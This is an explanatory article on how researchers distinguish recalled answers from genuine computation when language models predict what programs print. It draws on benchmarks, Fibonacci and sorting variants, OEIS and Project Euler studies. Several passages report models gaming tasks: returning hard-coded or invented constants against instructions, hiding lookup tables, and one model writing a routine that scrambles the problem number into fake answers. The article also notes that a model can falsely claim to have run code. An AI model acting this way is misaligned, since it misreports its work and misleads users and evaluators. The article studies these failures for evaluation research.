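# Telling recalled answers from real computation when language models report what a program outputs

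## How a model can arrive at a program's output

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can often state what a computer program prints without running it. Researchers call the task output prediction: stating what a given program returns or prints on a given input, without tools. They use it to measure how well a model follows code. A correct answer is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a model can reach it in ways that have little in common. This Python program is a simple case:

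```python
def f(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a

print(f(30))
```

A program starts with the pair 0 and 1. On each pass through its loop, it drops the older number and appends the sum of the two, and after thirty passes it prints 832040, the 30th Fibonacci number. A model could arrive at the same reply, "832040", in several ways. It may have repeated a figure from one of the many web pages that list Fibonacci numbers, or recognized the Fibonacci loop and supplied the value that goes with it. It may also have done the thirty additions, run the code in a Python interpreter and copied the result, or guessed.

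### Tokens, traces and tools

*Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a function that predicts the next token from the tokens before it. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The model's predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting a vast body of text, called the training data. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

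Much of the text that language models train on is code. In Dolma, an open collection of training text, code makes up about 13 percent (411 billion of 3.1 trillion tokens), according to *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026). When training data include the items of a test, or their answers, researchers call this contamination. Contamination can affect what a model writes even when the model copies nothing word for word. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose training data held a C function that maps the leading digits of a credit card number to the card's brand. The model wrote a function that shared almost no text with the original, so a search for copied strings would have missed it. Yet the function gave the same output as the original on nine of ten inputs, while a comparison model's function matched on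 none.

The program state is the values of all variables at one moment. After three passes of the Fibonacci loop, the state is a = 2, b = 3. An execution trace is the ordered list of executed steps with the program state after each. A test can cover the end or the middle of a trace, and *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) covers both. One of its programs reads a string of 1,002 alternating zeros and ones, and the model must predict the printed result (251502) and the variables after 501 passes, when the running total is 63250.

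Two settings change what a model can do with such a question. The first is reasoning mode, available in many current models, in which the model writes out working before it answers instead of answering more or less at once. The second is access to tools. A tool call is model output in a fixed format that the surrounding software treats as a request, for example to execute some code. The software executes the code and adds the result to the text the model continues from. Code that the model writes runs only if software outside the network executes it.

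### Five routes to one answer

A recalled output is one the model reproduces because that output, or text containing it, was in its training data. Models do this even when told not to. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (Adikari and Herath, 2026) describes an experiment in which three inexpensive models wrote Java code for 992 puzzles from Project Euler, a public site where each problem has a single numeric answer. The models were told not to insert known answers, but many of the methods they wrote returned a fixed number anyway. The researchers compared 1,843 of these constants with published answers, and 92 matched. Although the experiment concerned writing code rather than predicting output, it shows that a number given without any working may be recalled, but may also be made up, as was far more common here.

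A model takes the recognition shortcut when it identifies what a program is for and produces the expected result without following the program's steps. Sorting is the classic case, because knowing that a program sorts is enough to determine its output for any list. La Malfa and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, to simulate eight sorting routines on lists of up to 40 numbers. On the longest lists, the model wrote much less text than on shorter ones but still answered accurately. It had stopped tracing the routines and was just writing out the sorted list, which the researchers called a "lazy execution regime". The shortcut helps less with the Fibonacci program, because a model that recognises the loop knows which Fibonacci number to give but still has to recall or compute it.

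The same habit may explain an error reported in *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark of 800 short Python functions that set the standard format for testing output prediction. One function strips any trailing "a" characters from a string and then any trailing "e" characters. On "xxxxaaee", the first step removes nothing because the string ends in "e", so the correct output is "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", the output one would expect from a function meant to remove both letters. A slip in tracing the code could produce the same mistake, so this one example is only weak evidence of the habit.

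Simulation means deriving the output by following the program's instructions on the given input, in written steps or inside the network. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and tested them on a Fibonacci loop much like the one above, with the function renamed "f" so that its name gave no hint. A version trained to answer directly was right on four of five inputs. A version trained to predict the program state line by line was right on all five, including n = 103, which took 414 steps. The line-by-line version fairly clearly simulated the loop, but it is harder to tell how the direct version reached its four correct answers. It could have recalled them or used hidden computation, which is work done in the network's activations that does not appear in the text the model writes.

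A real run is execution of the code by an interpreter or compiled program, outside the model. Coding agents do this routinely.

A model can also arrive at the right output by a lucky guess. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, had experts read the explanations that accompanied correct predictions on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The experts judged 55.1 percent of the correct answers from the small model Llama 3.2 to be guesses based on flawed reasoning, compared with 0.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Some answers labelled as guesses could instead have been recalled, because a model can recall an output and still explain it badly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 came out after LiveCodeBench, so contamination may have helped them.

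What separates the routes is how each should behave when somebody changes the question:

| Route | New input | Slightly altered program | Changed language rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled output | Wrong, unless the new output is also in the training data | The familiar program's output | The output under the usual rules |
| Recognition shortcut | Right where the program's purpose makes the answer easy to produce | The familiar program's result | The result under the usual rules |
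| Simulation | Right, with more errors as steps multiply | About as accurate as on the original | About as accurate, if the model has registered the new rules |
| Real run | Right | Right | The output under the interpreter's own rules, unless someone builds an interpreter for the new ones |
| Lucky guess | Usually wrong | Usually wrong | Usually wrong |

Asking for f(31) instead of f(30) is a weak test, because the new answer, 1346269, is on the same public lists as 832040. Starting the loop from 3 and 7 instead of 0 and 1 is a better one. The altered program prints 7366967, but it is as long as the original and does as many additions, so the two form a matched pair. Changing the language itself goes a step further. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, give models written rules under which + means subtraction. Under that rule,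 the original Fibonacci program prints −832040 without any change to its code. Programs whose numbers overflow their allotted storage provide a similar test, since their real output also differs from the expected one.

Wrong answers can be more informative than right ones. A model that still replies 832040 after the starting values change is relying on its memory of the familiar program. A model that replies 7366957, which is one digit off, seems to have computed something but made an arithmetic error.

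Accuracy can also fall because the altered version is harder or because the model missed the change. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) addresses both possibilities. It treats a task as a function of an input and a "world", the conditions under which the task takes place. A general procedure should do about equally well in the default world and in an altered one of the same difficulty, while a procedure tied to the default world should do worse in the altered one. One of the paper's worlds is a fictional language identical to Python except that list positions start at 1 instead of 0. The paper pairs the main test with a much easier question under the same rules, such as looking up one item in a list. If a model passes this check but fails the main task, it noticed the new rule but could not apply it to the main task.

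### Mixed routes

A model can combine these routes. It may recall how an algorithm works and then carry it out on an input it has not seen before, which still counts as simulation. It may also combine recalled numbers with new arithmetic. For example, the altered Fibonacci program returns 7366967, which equals 3 × 514229 + 7 × 832040, where the two large numbers are the 29th and 30th Fibonacci numbers. A model that has memorized both can get the result with two multiplications and an addition, without simulating the loop.

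A model can also compute a program's output with a closed formula. A loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,234 gives 761995, as does the formula n(n + 1)/2. Using the formula is real computation and works for any n, but it is not simulation. Altering the program does not always reveal that a model used a formula. La Malfa and colleagues paired this summing loop with a variant that adds the even numbers and subtracts the odd ones. A model that only recognises the familiar sum will get the variant wrong, but the variant also has a formula, which for even n is n/2, here 617. A correct answer on the variant therefore rules out recall of the familiar answer but does not establish that the model followed the loop.

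Written reasoning helps models predict a program's output, but some of the gain may come from better recall rather than simulation. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, models scored 33.1 to 55.2 percentage points higher with reasoning on than with it off. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning also helped models answer simple factual questions, which require almost no derivation. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2 percent, compared with 20.6 percent with reasoning off. Recalling related facts along the way helped more. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but failed to produce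 directly, compared with 5 to 15 percent of facts they had not stored.

Recall probably plays only a small part in answers on the output-prediction benchmark, because its builders made their own inputs, and an input such as a string of 1,002 alternating digits is unlikely to have a published answer. When the program and input are both famous, a page of reasoning may do little more than help the model recall the answer.

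Maveli and colleagues draw a related distinction between three ways that models write code. Synthesising means reasoning from the problem statement to logic the model has not seen in that exact form. Retrieving means reconstructing a known algorithm from the weights, in wording that may be new. Reciting means reproducing a stretch of training text almost word for word. Synthesis fails on novel problems, retrieval fails when the form of the task differs from what was common in training, and recitation fails as soon as the expected text is missing. The researchers had 15 models write 77 well-known algorithms in seven programming languages. No two solutions to the same problem from different models were identical, and their average textual similarity was only 0.21. But both solutions took the same underlying approach in 80 percent of the pairs the researchers analysed for method, and they interpret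 this pattern as retrieval.

The distinction applies to output prediction only by analogy. Reciting corresponds closely to recalling an output. Retrieving corresponds less closely, because a model that retrieves an algorithm must still apply it to the input to get an output. A model that retrieves only the program's purpose is taking the recognition shortcut. The closest match to synthesis is working out what the code does from the code itself, either by simulating it or by finding a formula. Maveli and colleagues concede that outward behaviour cannot fully separate retrieval from synthesis in their experiment. They write that separating them would require either a way to trace which training examples caused an answer or probes on which the two would behave differently. Such probes are easier to make for output prediction, because changing one line of a program is easy and an interpreter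 can produce the new correct answer.

### Why the route matters

How a model arrives at its answers affects whether its score carries over to new programs. *Where Induction Runs Out* (2026) examined tests built on a public encyclopedia of number sequences and found that a Llama model was retrieving entries, not inferring the rules behind them. A high score earned by retrieval is little guide to how a model would do on an unpublished sequence. Simulation should transfer to unfamiliar code, within the limits of length and arithmetic. Even so, skill at output prediction may not improve a coding agent that can run its code. According to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, when Meta added execution traces to the training of an 8-billion-parameter version of its Code World Model, accuracy on CRUXEval's output task rose from 44.6 to 73.9 percent, but the score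 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, went from 18.6 to 18.4.

A developer who asks what a script prints and gets a number back needs to know whether an interpreter produced it, because a model can falsely claim to have run the code. The recognition shortcut, in which a model recognizes a familiar program and recalls its usual output, is a particular problem in debugging. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical failure, in which someone slightly changes the loop bounds of a standard sorting program and the model still gives the standard sorted output. A sorting routine with a bug is also an altered version of a standard program, so a model that takes the shortcut will report what the code was meant to print, and the bug will go unnoticed.

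## Famous sequences and published answers

A correct answer is the weakest evidence of computation when the answer is famous. The Fibonacci program's output, 832040, is widely published. Suppose a model gets it right 99 times in 100, whether it recalls the number or works through the thirty additions. A correct reply then doesn't change the odds that the model recalled the answer rather than computed it. The same is true of any program with a published output, and there are many of them.

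### How answers reach the training data

The obvious source of published answers is the public On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which held 391,710 entries in January 2026, according to the paper *IntSeqBERT* (2026). Each entry gives a sequence's definition and first terms, so it also lists the first outputs of any program that computes the sequence. The entries are also easy for machines to read.

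Answers to programming puzzles spread in a less orderly way. Project Euler keeps its answers private and asks solvers to do the same. *Why do I publish my solutions?*, a page on a site of worked solutions, quotes the request, "Please do not deprive others of going through the same process", but defends publishing on the grounds that explaining a solution is how you make sure you understood it. Project Nayuki's *Project Euler solutions* includes a file of bare numerical answers, with copies on two code-hosting sites. *People often ask me "how can I get into competitive programming?"*, from the teaching site freeCodeCamp, challenges learners to solve the first 100 problems in order and put their code on GitHub, another code-hosting site.

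These habits favour the early problems. Project Nayuki covers every one of the first 100, but only 13 of those numbered above 400.

A program that tests for real computation needs a new output as well as new code. Project Euler's seventh problem, for example, asks for the 10,001st prime. A tester could write a program for it unlike any on the web, but a model that recognised what the program computes could still recall the number from a published answer file.

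### Training with and without an item

The cleanest way to test whether an answer depends on a model having seen a particular training item is to train the model twice. The item consists of an opening p and a continuation x. A target model trains on a dataset that contains the item, and a reference model trains on the same dataset without it. Both models then continue p, always choosing the most probable next token. If only the target model outputs x, the item is counterfactually memorised. If both output x, a competent model may be able to produce x without having seen the item, or the dataset may have contained other copies of it.

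One test for recall compares the model with a reference model trained without the answer. The main obstacle for famous outputs is that they appear on many pages. For 832040, the 30th Fibonacci number, researchers would have to remove every page that lists it from the reference model's training data. Training a large model twice is also very expensive, so researchers use approximations.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, the June 2026 study with the credit card function, extends the idea from text to behaviour. It counts a training function as functionally memorised if the target model's version matches the original's behaviour on at least 80 percent of test inputs, shares little text with the original, and the reference model's version fails the behaviour test. The reference was an earlier snapshot of the same model, or a close relative, that had not yet been trained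 on the code in question. The researchers tested two sizes of the open model OLMo 3 and two older code models on functions in five programming languages. They kept only functions with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules, because a model could easily reinvent a generic one.

Each model received a function's signature (its name and arguments) and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and wrote the rest of the function. A coding agent then created ten inputs for each function, ran the original and both versions on them, and compared everything the code returned, printed or changed.

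Across these setups, 0.3 to 3.4 percent of the functions met all three conditions. The rates were 1.0 to 3.4 percent for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo and 0.7 to 2.8 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one. A text comparison would have missed 92.2 percent of the larger model's functions that the execution test flagged. On C code, the larger reference model, which had not gone through that stage of training, still matched the original's behaviour on 6.3 percent of functions, so a raw match rate would have badly overstated memorisation.

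The comparison could overstate or understate memorisation. The target models trained on more than the test functions, so some of their advantage may come from being better at coding in general. Some of the code had also already appeared in the reference models' training, which would hide memorisation. The percentages are also for obscure functions. Python functions that the larger OLMo reproduced in behaviour but not in wording had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it reproduced neither way. A textbook sorting routine or Fibonacci loop presumably has far more.

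The study concerns writing code, but it also bears on output prediction. Finding no match for a program in the training corpus is only weak evidence that the model worked out the output, because the corpus may contain the same logic written differently.

### Sequences that a model recognises

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can search the training data or train a reference model, and statistical detectors that look for suspiciously high token probabilities do poorly on code. An easier approach is to ask the model whether it recognises each item, then compare its accuracy on the items it says it recognises with its accuracy on the rest. Sabilashan Ganeshan, an independent researcher, did this with OEIS sequences in *Where Induction Runs Out*, published in August 2026. The study also measures difficulty in a way that does not depend on how well known a sequence is.

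The measure is description length, the number of bits it takes to write a sequence down. Listing the terms always works. If the sequence follows a rule, it may be shorter to write the rule and the first few terms. Ganeshan considered rules called recurrences, in which each term follows from a fixed number of earlier ones. In the Fibonacci rule, two neighbouring terms minus the next one give zero. The bits add up as follows:

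- 3 bits to state that the rule reaches two places along
- 1 bit to state that its coefficients are constants
- 12 bits for the coefficients 1, 1 and −1, at 4 bits each
- 6 bits for the starting terms 0 and 1

The total is 22 bits, while listing the first 34 Fibonacci numbers takes 759.

On this view, a sequence's difficulty depends on how many terms a learner needs to identify the rule. The Fibonacci sequence requires seven. Seven terms contain five runs of three neighbours, and each run gives one equation for the three unknown coefficients. Three equations are enough to find the coefficients, and the method requires the other two as a check. By then, the rule already takes fewer bits to state than the seven terms, which take 41 bits to list with the same code. The Padovan sequence, a lesser-known relative whose rule spans four terms, requires nine terms by the same count.

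The size of the numbers makes no difference. Ganeshan started the Fibonacci rule from 0 and a trillion instead of 0 and 1, and seven terms were still enough. So two sequences can be equally hard to work out even if one is much more famous.

Ganeshan sorted 60 sequences into three groups. In the easy group, one recurrence fits from the point of discovery onward. In the second, an early recurrence breaks down and a longer one replaces it. In the third, which Ganeshan calls the wilderness, a recurrence fits the opening terms but none fits the whole sequence, though each sequence is still defined in some other way. Ganeshan gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B the first 20 terms of every sequence and asked each model to give the next three, supply a formula or decline to, rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and state whether it recognised the sequence. Twelve of the 180 calls failed,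 so some of the totals below are uneven.

Ganeshan had registered in advance the hypothesis that models would be confidently wrong on the wilderness sequences, offering formulas where the method finds none. Instead, they mostly declined. Claude declined on 11 of 17 sequences, GPT-4o on 19 of 20 and Llama on 17 of 19. Wrong continuations with a confidence of 4 or 5 were more common on the easy sequences. Llama gave them on 13 of 20 easy sequences and 4 of 19 wilderness ones, GPT-4o on 9 of 20 and 1 of 20, and Claude on 3 of 17 and 2 of 17.

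Splitting the easy group by recognition gives these counts of correct continuations:

| Model | Said it recognised the sequence | Said it did not | All easy sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 7 | 12 of 17 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 11 | 4 of 9 | 8 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 6 | 0 of 14 | 5 of 20 |

Llama's result is striking even in a sample this small. If recognition made no difference, all five of its correct answers would fall among the six sequences it said it recognised only about once in 2,600 tries. Claude's gap is much weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about three times in ten. GPT-4o did slightly worse on the sequences it said it recognised than on the others.

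The table fits with Llama retrieving OEIS entries, but not with the further claim in *Where Induction Runs Out* that retrieval also explains its confident errors on easy sequences. Llama got only one recognised sequence wrong, so at least 12 of its 13 confident errors were on sequences it had labelled as unrecognised. More likely, easy sequences look regular, and a model confidently extends a regular pattern whether or not it has the right rule.

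Recognition is also ambiguous, because a model that recognises the Fibonacci numbers may recall the next three terms or recall the rule and add. A model can also claim to recognise a sequence it has never seen, or fail to mention one it has memorised. GPT-4o's seven errors on "recognised" sequences suggest that some of its claims were false. Still, separating recognised sequences from the rest takes one extra question and can completely change how a score is interpreted. Llama's 25 percent on the easy group falls to zero when the sequences it recognised are excluded.

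### Programs that hide a lookup table

A recalled output can also arrive by way of a real run. Here is a function that a model might write when somebody asks for a program that computes Fibonacci numbers:

```python
def fib(n):
    return [0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34][n]
```

When an interpreter runs this code, it returns the right number for n from 0 to 9 without adding any numbers. The model supplied the list when it wrote the function, so the program only looks up an entry.

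O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) designed a test for this problem in *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks*, and later extended it to models from 2025. They chose 500 of the oldest sequences in the OEIS and 500 of the newest. In each group, the OEIS labels 250 sequences easy and 250 hard. Models received each sequence's name and OEIS comments, and had to write a Python program that prints the nth term within a few seconds. The instructions forbade lookup tables.

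To enforce the rule, the researchers had GPT-4o read every program and flag those that contained a lookup table. A flagged program scored zero even if all its outputs were correct. One researcher also judged a sample by hand without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, and the two agreed 86 percent of the time. After GPT-4o received six examples with human verdicts, agreement on a fresh sample rose to 95 percent. Some disagreement is probably unavoidable, because a program may reasonably store a few starting values, and when those become a lookup table is a matter of judgment.

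Among the newest models in the study, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro had no flagged programs on either the easy or the hard sequences, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 3.2 percent flagged on the easy sequences and 22.0 percent on the hard ones. The detector disagrees with a human on one program in twenty, so detector error could account for most of the 3.2 percent but not most of the 22.0 percent. A model with no flagged programs can still perform worse, as GPT-5 Pro averaged 35.4 on the easy sequences, compared with 65.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

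A program that uses a lookup table does not compute its output, but the model may not have recalled the entries. It may have worked them out before writing the code, copied them from comments in the prompt or made them up. Comparing old and new sequences helps identify recall, since older models had little chance to memorise the new ones. Of the 21 models tested on both sets, 19 used lookup tables more often on the old hard sequences than on the new hard ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 55.0 percent on the old and 37.6 percent on the new, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 47.2 percent on the old and 22.0 percent on the new.

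Recall is a natural explanation, but the old sequences also differ in kind. They include Ramsey numbers, which are so hard to compute that mathematicians know only a few of them, so a model asked for a fast program can do little except write a table. OpenAI's o3 averaged 81.8 on the old easy sequences and 73.6 on the new easy ones, as we would expect from contamination. On the hard sequences, it scored lower on the old set (25.4) than on the new one (29.7), partly because the old set is so difficult and partly because each flagged table scored zero.

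### Project Euler answers

The Project Euler experiment by Adikari and Herath, published in September 2026, offers a finer scale than old against new, because the site numbers its problems in order of publication. Overall, as already noted, 92 of the 1,843 constants that the models returned matched published answers. The models worked through two coding tools and with two versions of the prompt, which made eight configurations and 7,593 Java methods in all. A program then sorted the methods by what each did to produce its answer:

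| What the method does | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| Attempts the computation and returns the result | 4,434 |
| Contains real code but replaces the result with a constant | 246 |
| Returns a bare constant | 1,280 |
| Returns an invented value, with a comment that it is a placeholder or that real computation is still needed | 317 |
| Returns a sentence where a number belongs | 100 |
| Never sets an answer | 1,216 |

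The paper gives the share of methods that do not compute what they return as 38.4 percent in its results and 37.8 percent in its conclusion. The counts support the higher figure, since the last four rows add up to 2,913 of 7,593. Neither figure includes the 246 methods that contain real code but discard its result. These also return a value they did not compute, and including them raises the share to 41.6 percent. The abstract mentions eight classes, but the paper defines and uses the six above.

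The search for constants missed one kind of method. In one configuration, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a routine that takes the problem's number, multiplies it by 97, adds 13 and scrambles the result into something that looks like an answer. The routine never uses the problem itself. All 792 methods that used it ran quickly and without errors, but none gave a correct answer. The paper also reports that the model attempted no genuine computation or discarded the result for 864 problems in that configuration, but this count includes 72 methods that returned constants or placeholders instead of using the routine. The sorting program seems to have put the 792 methods in the table's last row, although they did return numbers when they ran.

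The evidence about recall comes from the constants. For problems 1 to 100, 44.3 percent of them matched the published answer, compared with 0.1 percent from problem 401 onward. Of the 92 matches, 91 were at or below problem 345. This roughly follows the coverage of the public answer lists, which include many early problems but quickly become sparse. Adikari and Herath interpret the pattern as a change from recalling answers to inventing them, with the models returning a number without computing it in both cases. Results varied greatly between models. With one prompt, 15 of GPT-5.4 mini's 16 constants were right, while Claude Haiku 4.5, working in the coding tool Cursor, returned 387 constants over the two prompts, none of which matched.

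A few of the matches may not come from recall. Project Euler's first problem asks for the sum of the multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000. This takes three short sums with a standard formula, which a model might do in hidden computation. A model is much less likely to have found the 10,001st prime that way.

### Telling recall from difficulty

Early Project Euler problems are better known than late ones, but they are also easier, so recall and rising difficulty would both make accuracy fall from early problems to late ones. In the Java experiment, with the prompt that asked for a separate class for each problem, GPT-5.4 mini attempted real computation on 577 problems. It got 14.0 percent of those right, and none of its correct answers came after problem 200. Much of that fall must be due to difficulty, because these methods did try to compute the answers.

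Models solve fewer of the harder problems even when every problem is new. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations, some with retries or tools, at problems 943 to 992, which the site published between May 2025 and April 2026. They measured each problem's difficulty by the geometric mean of its five fastest human solvers' times, which limits the effect of one slow solver. Success fell as human time rose. An exponential decay, in which each extra hour of human time reduces the chance of success by the same proportion, fit the results moderately well for most models.

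The best configurations still solved about half of the problems that took those fast humans 2.5 to 4.3 hours. Models from 2026 can therefore solve many new problems without an answer list to draw on. A drop that looked like proof of recall in an older model may have been partly due to that model's limited ability.

Human solving time is a useful control for difficulty because it does not depend on any model's training data. A tester can group old and new problems by solving time and compare accuracy only within each group. If models are still more accurate on the old problems, difficulty is a less likely explanation. Solving times are also biased, because the clock starts when the site publishes a problem rather than when a solver opens it, so the researchers used only the five fastest solvers.

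Another control is to test whether accuracy rises with exposure among problems of similar difficulty. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) did this in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose training data largely ended in September 2021. They counted how often each problem from Project Euler and the programming-contest site Codeforces appeared on GitHub. They then regressed the models' success on that count and the site's own difficulty rating, separately for problems from before and after the cutoff.

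On Codeforces, where the models wrote code, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the GitHub count raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 4.5 percent on the 6,738 problems from before the cutoff. The count made no difference on the 1,378 newer problems, although difficulty mattered in both groups. Difficulty alone does not easily explain this pattern, because popularity stopped helping once the model could no longer have read the solutions. Popular problems may be easier in some way that the ratings miss, but that advantage should have persisted after the cutoff.

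On Project Euler, where the models had to give only the final answer, the effect for older problems was much larger, at 47.8 percent. Neither model solved any of the 72 problems from after the cutoff, so the effect of popularity can't be estimated for them. Their failure on these problems is consistent with recall of the older answers, but equally consistent with the later problems being far too hard for a 2023 model that had to answer without running code.

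Such checks must also ensure that the mix of questions has not changed. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of how well models forecast events, found accuracy 5 to 26 percentage points higher on questions settled before a model's training cutoff. The gap between commercial cloud models and locally run ones shrank from 35.8 to 8.9 percent when the researchers kept only questions resolved after every model's training cutoff. Because they had added newer questions during the study, they also recomputed the gap on the 48 such questions from the original set.

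Comparing models with different training cutoffs can also help separate exposure from difficulty. Suppose model A was trained before a set of problems appeared and model B was trained after. If the new problems are just harder than the old ones, both models should do worse on them. If A's score falls by 40 points and B's by 10, the 30-point difference suggests that exposure matters. But B is usually also more capable, so it may be better at hard problems for that reason. The with-and-without training comparison avoids this problem by holding both the item and the model's design fixed, so it remains the standard that the other controls approximate.

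Most of these controls need hundreds of dated problems. Someone with only one famous program has to make a new item by altering that program while keeping the amount of work the same.

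## Changing the program, the input or the rules

Bubble sort, a staple of introductory courses, is a convenient program to alter. It goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order:

```python
def bubble_sort(items):
    n = len(items)
    for i in range(n):
        for j in range(n - i - 1):
            if items[j] > items[j + 1]:
                items[j], items[j + 1] = items[j + 1], items[j]
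    return items

print(bubble_sort([5, 2, 4, 1, 3]))
```

The program prints [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. A tester could alter it in four ways, listed here from the weakest test to the strongest:

| Alteration | Correct output | What stops working | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input: [9, 6, 8, 2, 7] | [2, 6, 7, 8, 9] | Recalling the output, unless the new one is published too | Knowing that the program sorts; simulation |
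| Meaningless names for the function and variables | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | Recognising the program by its names | Recognising it by its structure; recalling the output; simulation |
| Two passes only: `range(2)` in the outer loop | [2, 1, 3, 4, 5] | Recalling the familiar output; assuming that the program sorts | Simulation; a real run |
| A written rule that > means "less than" | [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] | Recalling the familiar output; a real run in ordinary Python | Simulation under the new rule; noticing that the program now sorts in descending order |

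Changing the input is easiest, but it helps very little here, because a model that recognizes the program can use the same shortcut on any list. New inputs work better on programs whose output is hard to work out even when their purpose is known, such as one that scrambles a string. Longer inputs mainly test how accurately a model can trace a program.

Renaming doesn't change a program's correct output, so a model that recalls the output will still be right. But names reveal a program's purpose, so it makes sense to remove them first. Marinov and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which CodeBERT, an older and much smaller model, did substantially worse at code analysis when nonsense or misleading names replaced the real ones.

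Stopping the sort after two passes changes the answer. The altered program makes 7 comparisons instead of 10, so extra work can't explain why a model fails only on this version. If the model replies [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], it has given the result of the familiar program. The altered program also has no familiar purpose. This makes it a better test than reversing the sort order, because a model can write out a list in descending order as easily as in ascending order.

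New rules can also reveal that the program was actually run without the model disclosing it, because an ordinary Python interpreter would not apply those rules and would still print the list in ascending order. But the model has to read the new rules, remember them and apply them instead of the usual ones, so a wrong answer has more possible causes.

### Five matched pairs

An early experiment with small changes of meaning comes from La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, the work that the 2025 study of sorting routines extends. They paired five well-known programs with variants of similar length and cost:

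- the Fibonacci numbers, and the Padovan numbers
- bubble sort in ascending order, and in descending order
- the sum of the first n whole numbers, and the same sum with the odd numbers subtracted
- a test of whether n is prime, and a test of whether n + 1 is
- the sum of the first n numbers in a Collatz sequence (which halves even numbers, and triples odd ones and adds one), and the sum of only the even ones

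For each familiar program, the researchers used the version most common on GitHub. They replaced function names that revealed what the code did, in both the familiar program and its variant. They then ran 50 simulations each with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. All three models were accurate on the familiar programs and much less accurate on the variants.

The programs in each pair take fairly similar amounts of computation. For n = 10, the Fibonacci loop makes nine passes with three assignments each, and the Padovan loop makes eight passes with four. The Padovan numbers are also smaller (the result is 12, compared with 55), so the arithmetic is no harder.

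Some of the pairs are weak tests for other reasons. The Padovan sequence is in public lists, so a model could recall its terms too. The two prime-number programs give yes-or-no answers and often agree. For n = 8, both return False because neither 8 nor 9 is prime, so a model that overlooks the added 1 still answers correctly. Only inputs on which the two programs disagree can reveal the mistake.

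The researchers also tried to prevent shortcuts with a prompt they call Chain of Simulation, which asks the model to simulate the program instruction by instruction, report the trace after each iteration, and only then give the output. It helped only marginally on the variants. If the models had been able to trace the variants but had taken a shortcut by default, the prompt should have restored most of the lost accuracy. Either the models could not trace reliably, or they kept following the familiar pattern while writing what looked like a trace.

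On programs with nested loops, the prompt made Llama 3 70B more accurate but GPT-4 less accurate. La Malfa and colleagues attribute GPT-4's better results without the prompt to pattern recognition, since it often reached the right total without working through the loops. A model that becomes less accurate when it has to show every step may therefore have reached its earlier answers without following those steps, or it may make more mistakes because a long trace gives it more chances to make them.

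### Lazy execution

The length of a model's reply is another clue to whether it recalled the answer or computed it. In the sorting experiments described earlier, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave short but accurate replies on the longest lists. Its accuracy was only weakly related to how much work a sorting routine involves and depended more on how well known the routine was. With less common routines, the models traced the code as asked but made mistakes even on short lists.

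It is less clear how far this "lazy execution" extends to other models. In the main text of their 2025 version, La Malfa and colleagues say that the same trends affect GPT-4 and Llama 3, but in the caption to GPT-4's results they say that it kept simulating on long inputs. GPT-4 did write less than Llama 3 70B on programs with three or more nested loops, so it may have taken shortcuts only on some kinds of program.

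A model that gives a short reply may have taken a shortcut, or it may have done the computation without writing it out. Its mistakes can help show which. In one of the paper's examples, a list contained the number 58 four times, but the model's sorted list contained it only three times. Bubble sort only swaps elements, so it cannot lose one. The missing 58 suggests that the model was writing out a plausible sorted list, although a model that copied the whole list after every pass could also drop a number by accident.

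### A detector that fails on code

Testing directly whether a model was trained on a program would be simpler than altering the program. Shi and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2023, using only the tokens in a text that the model rates least probable. A text from the training data usually contains fewer words with very low probability than a new text does. So if even the least probable tokens are fairly likely, the model was probably trained on the text.

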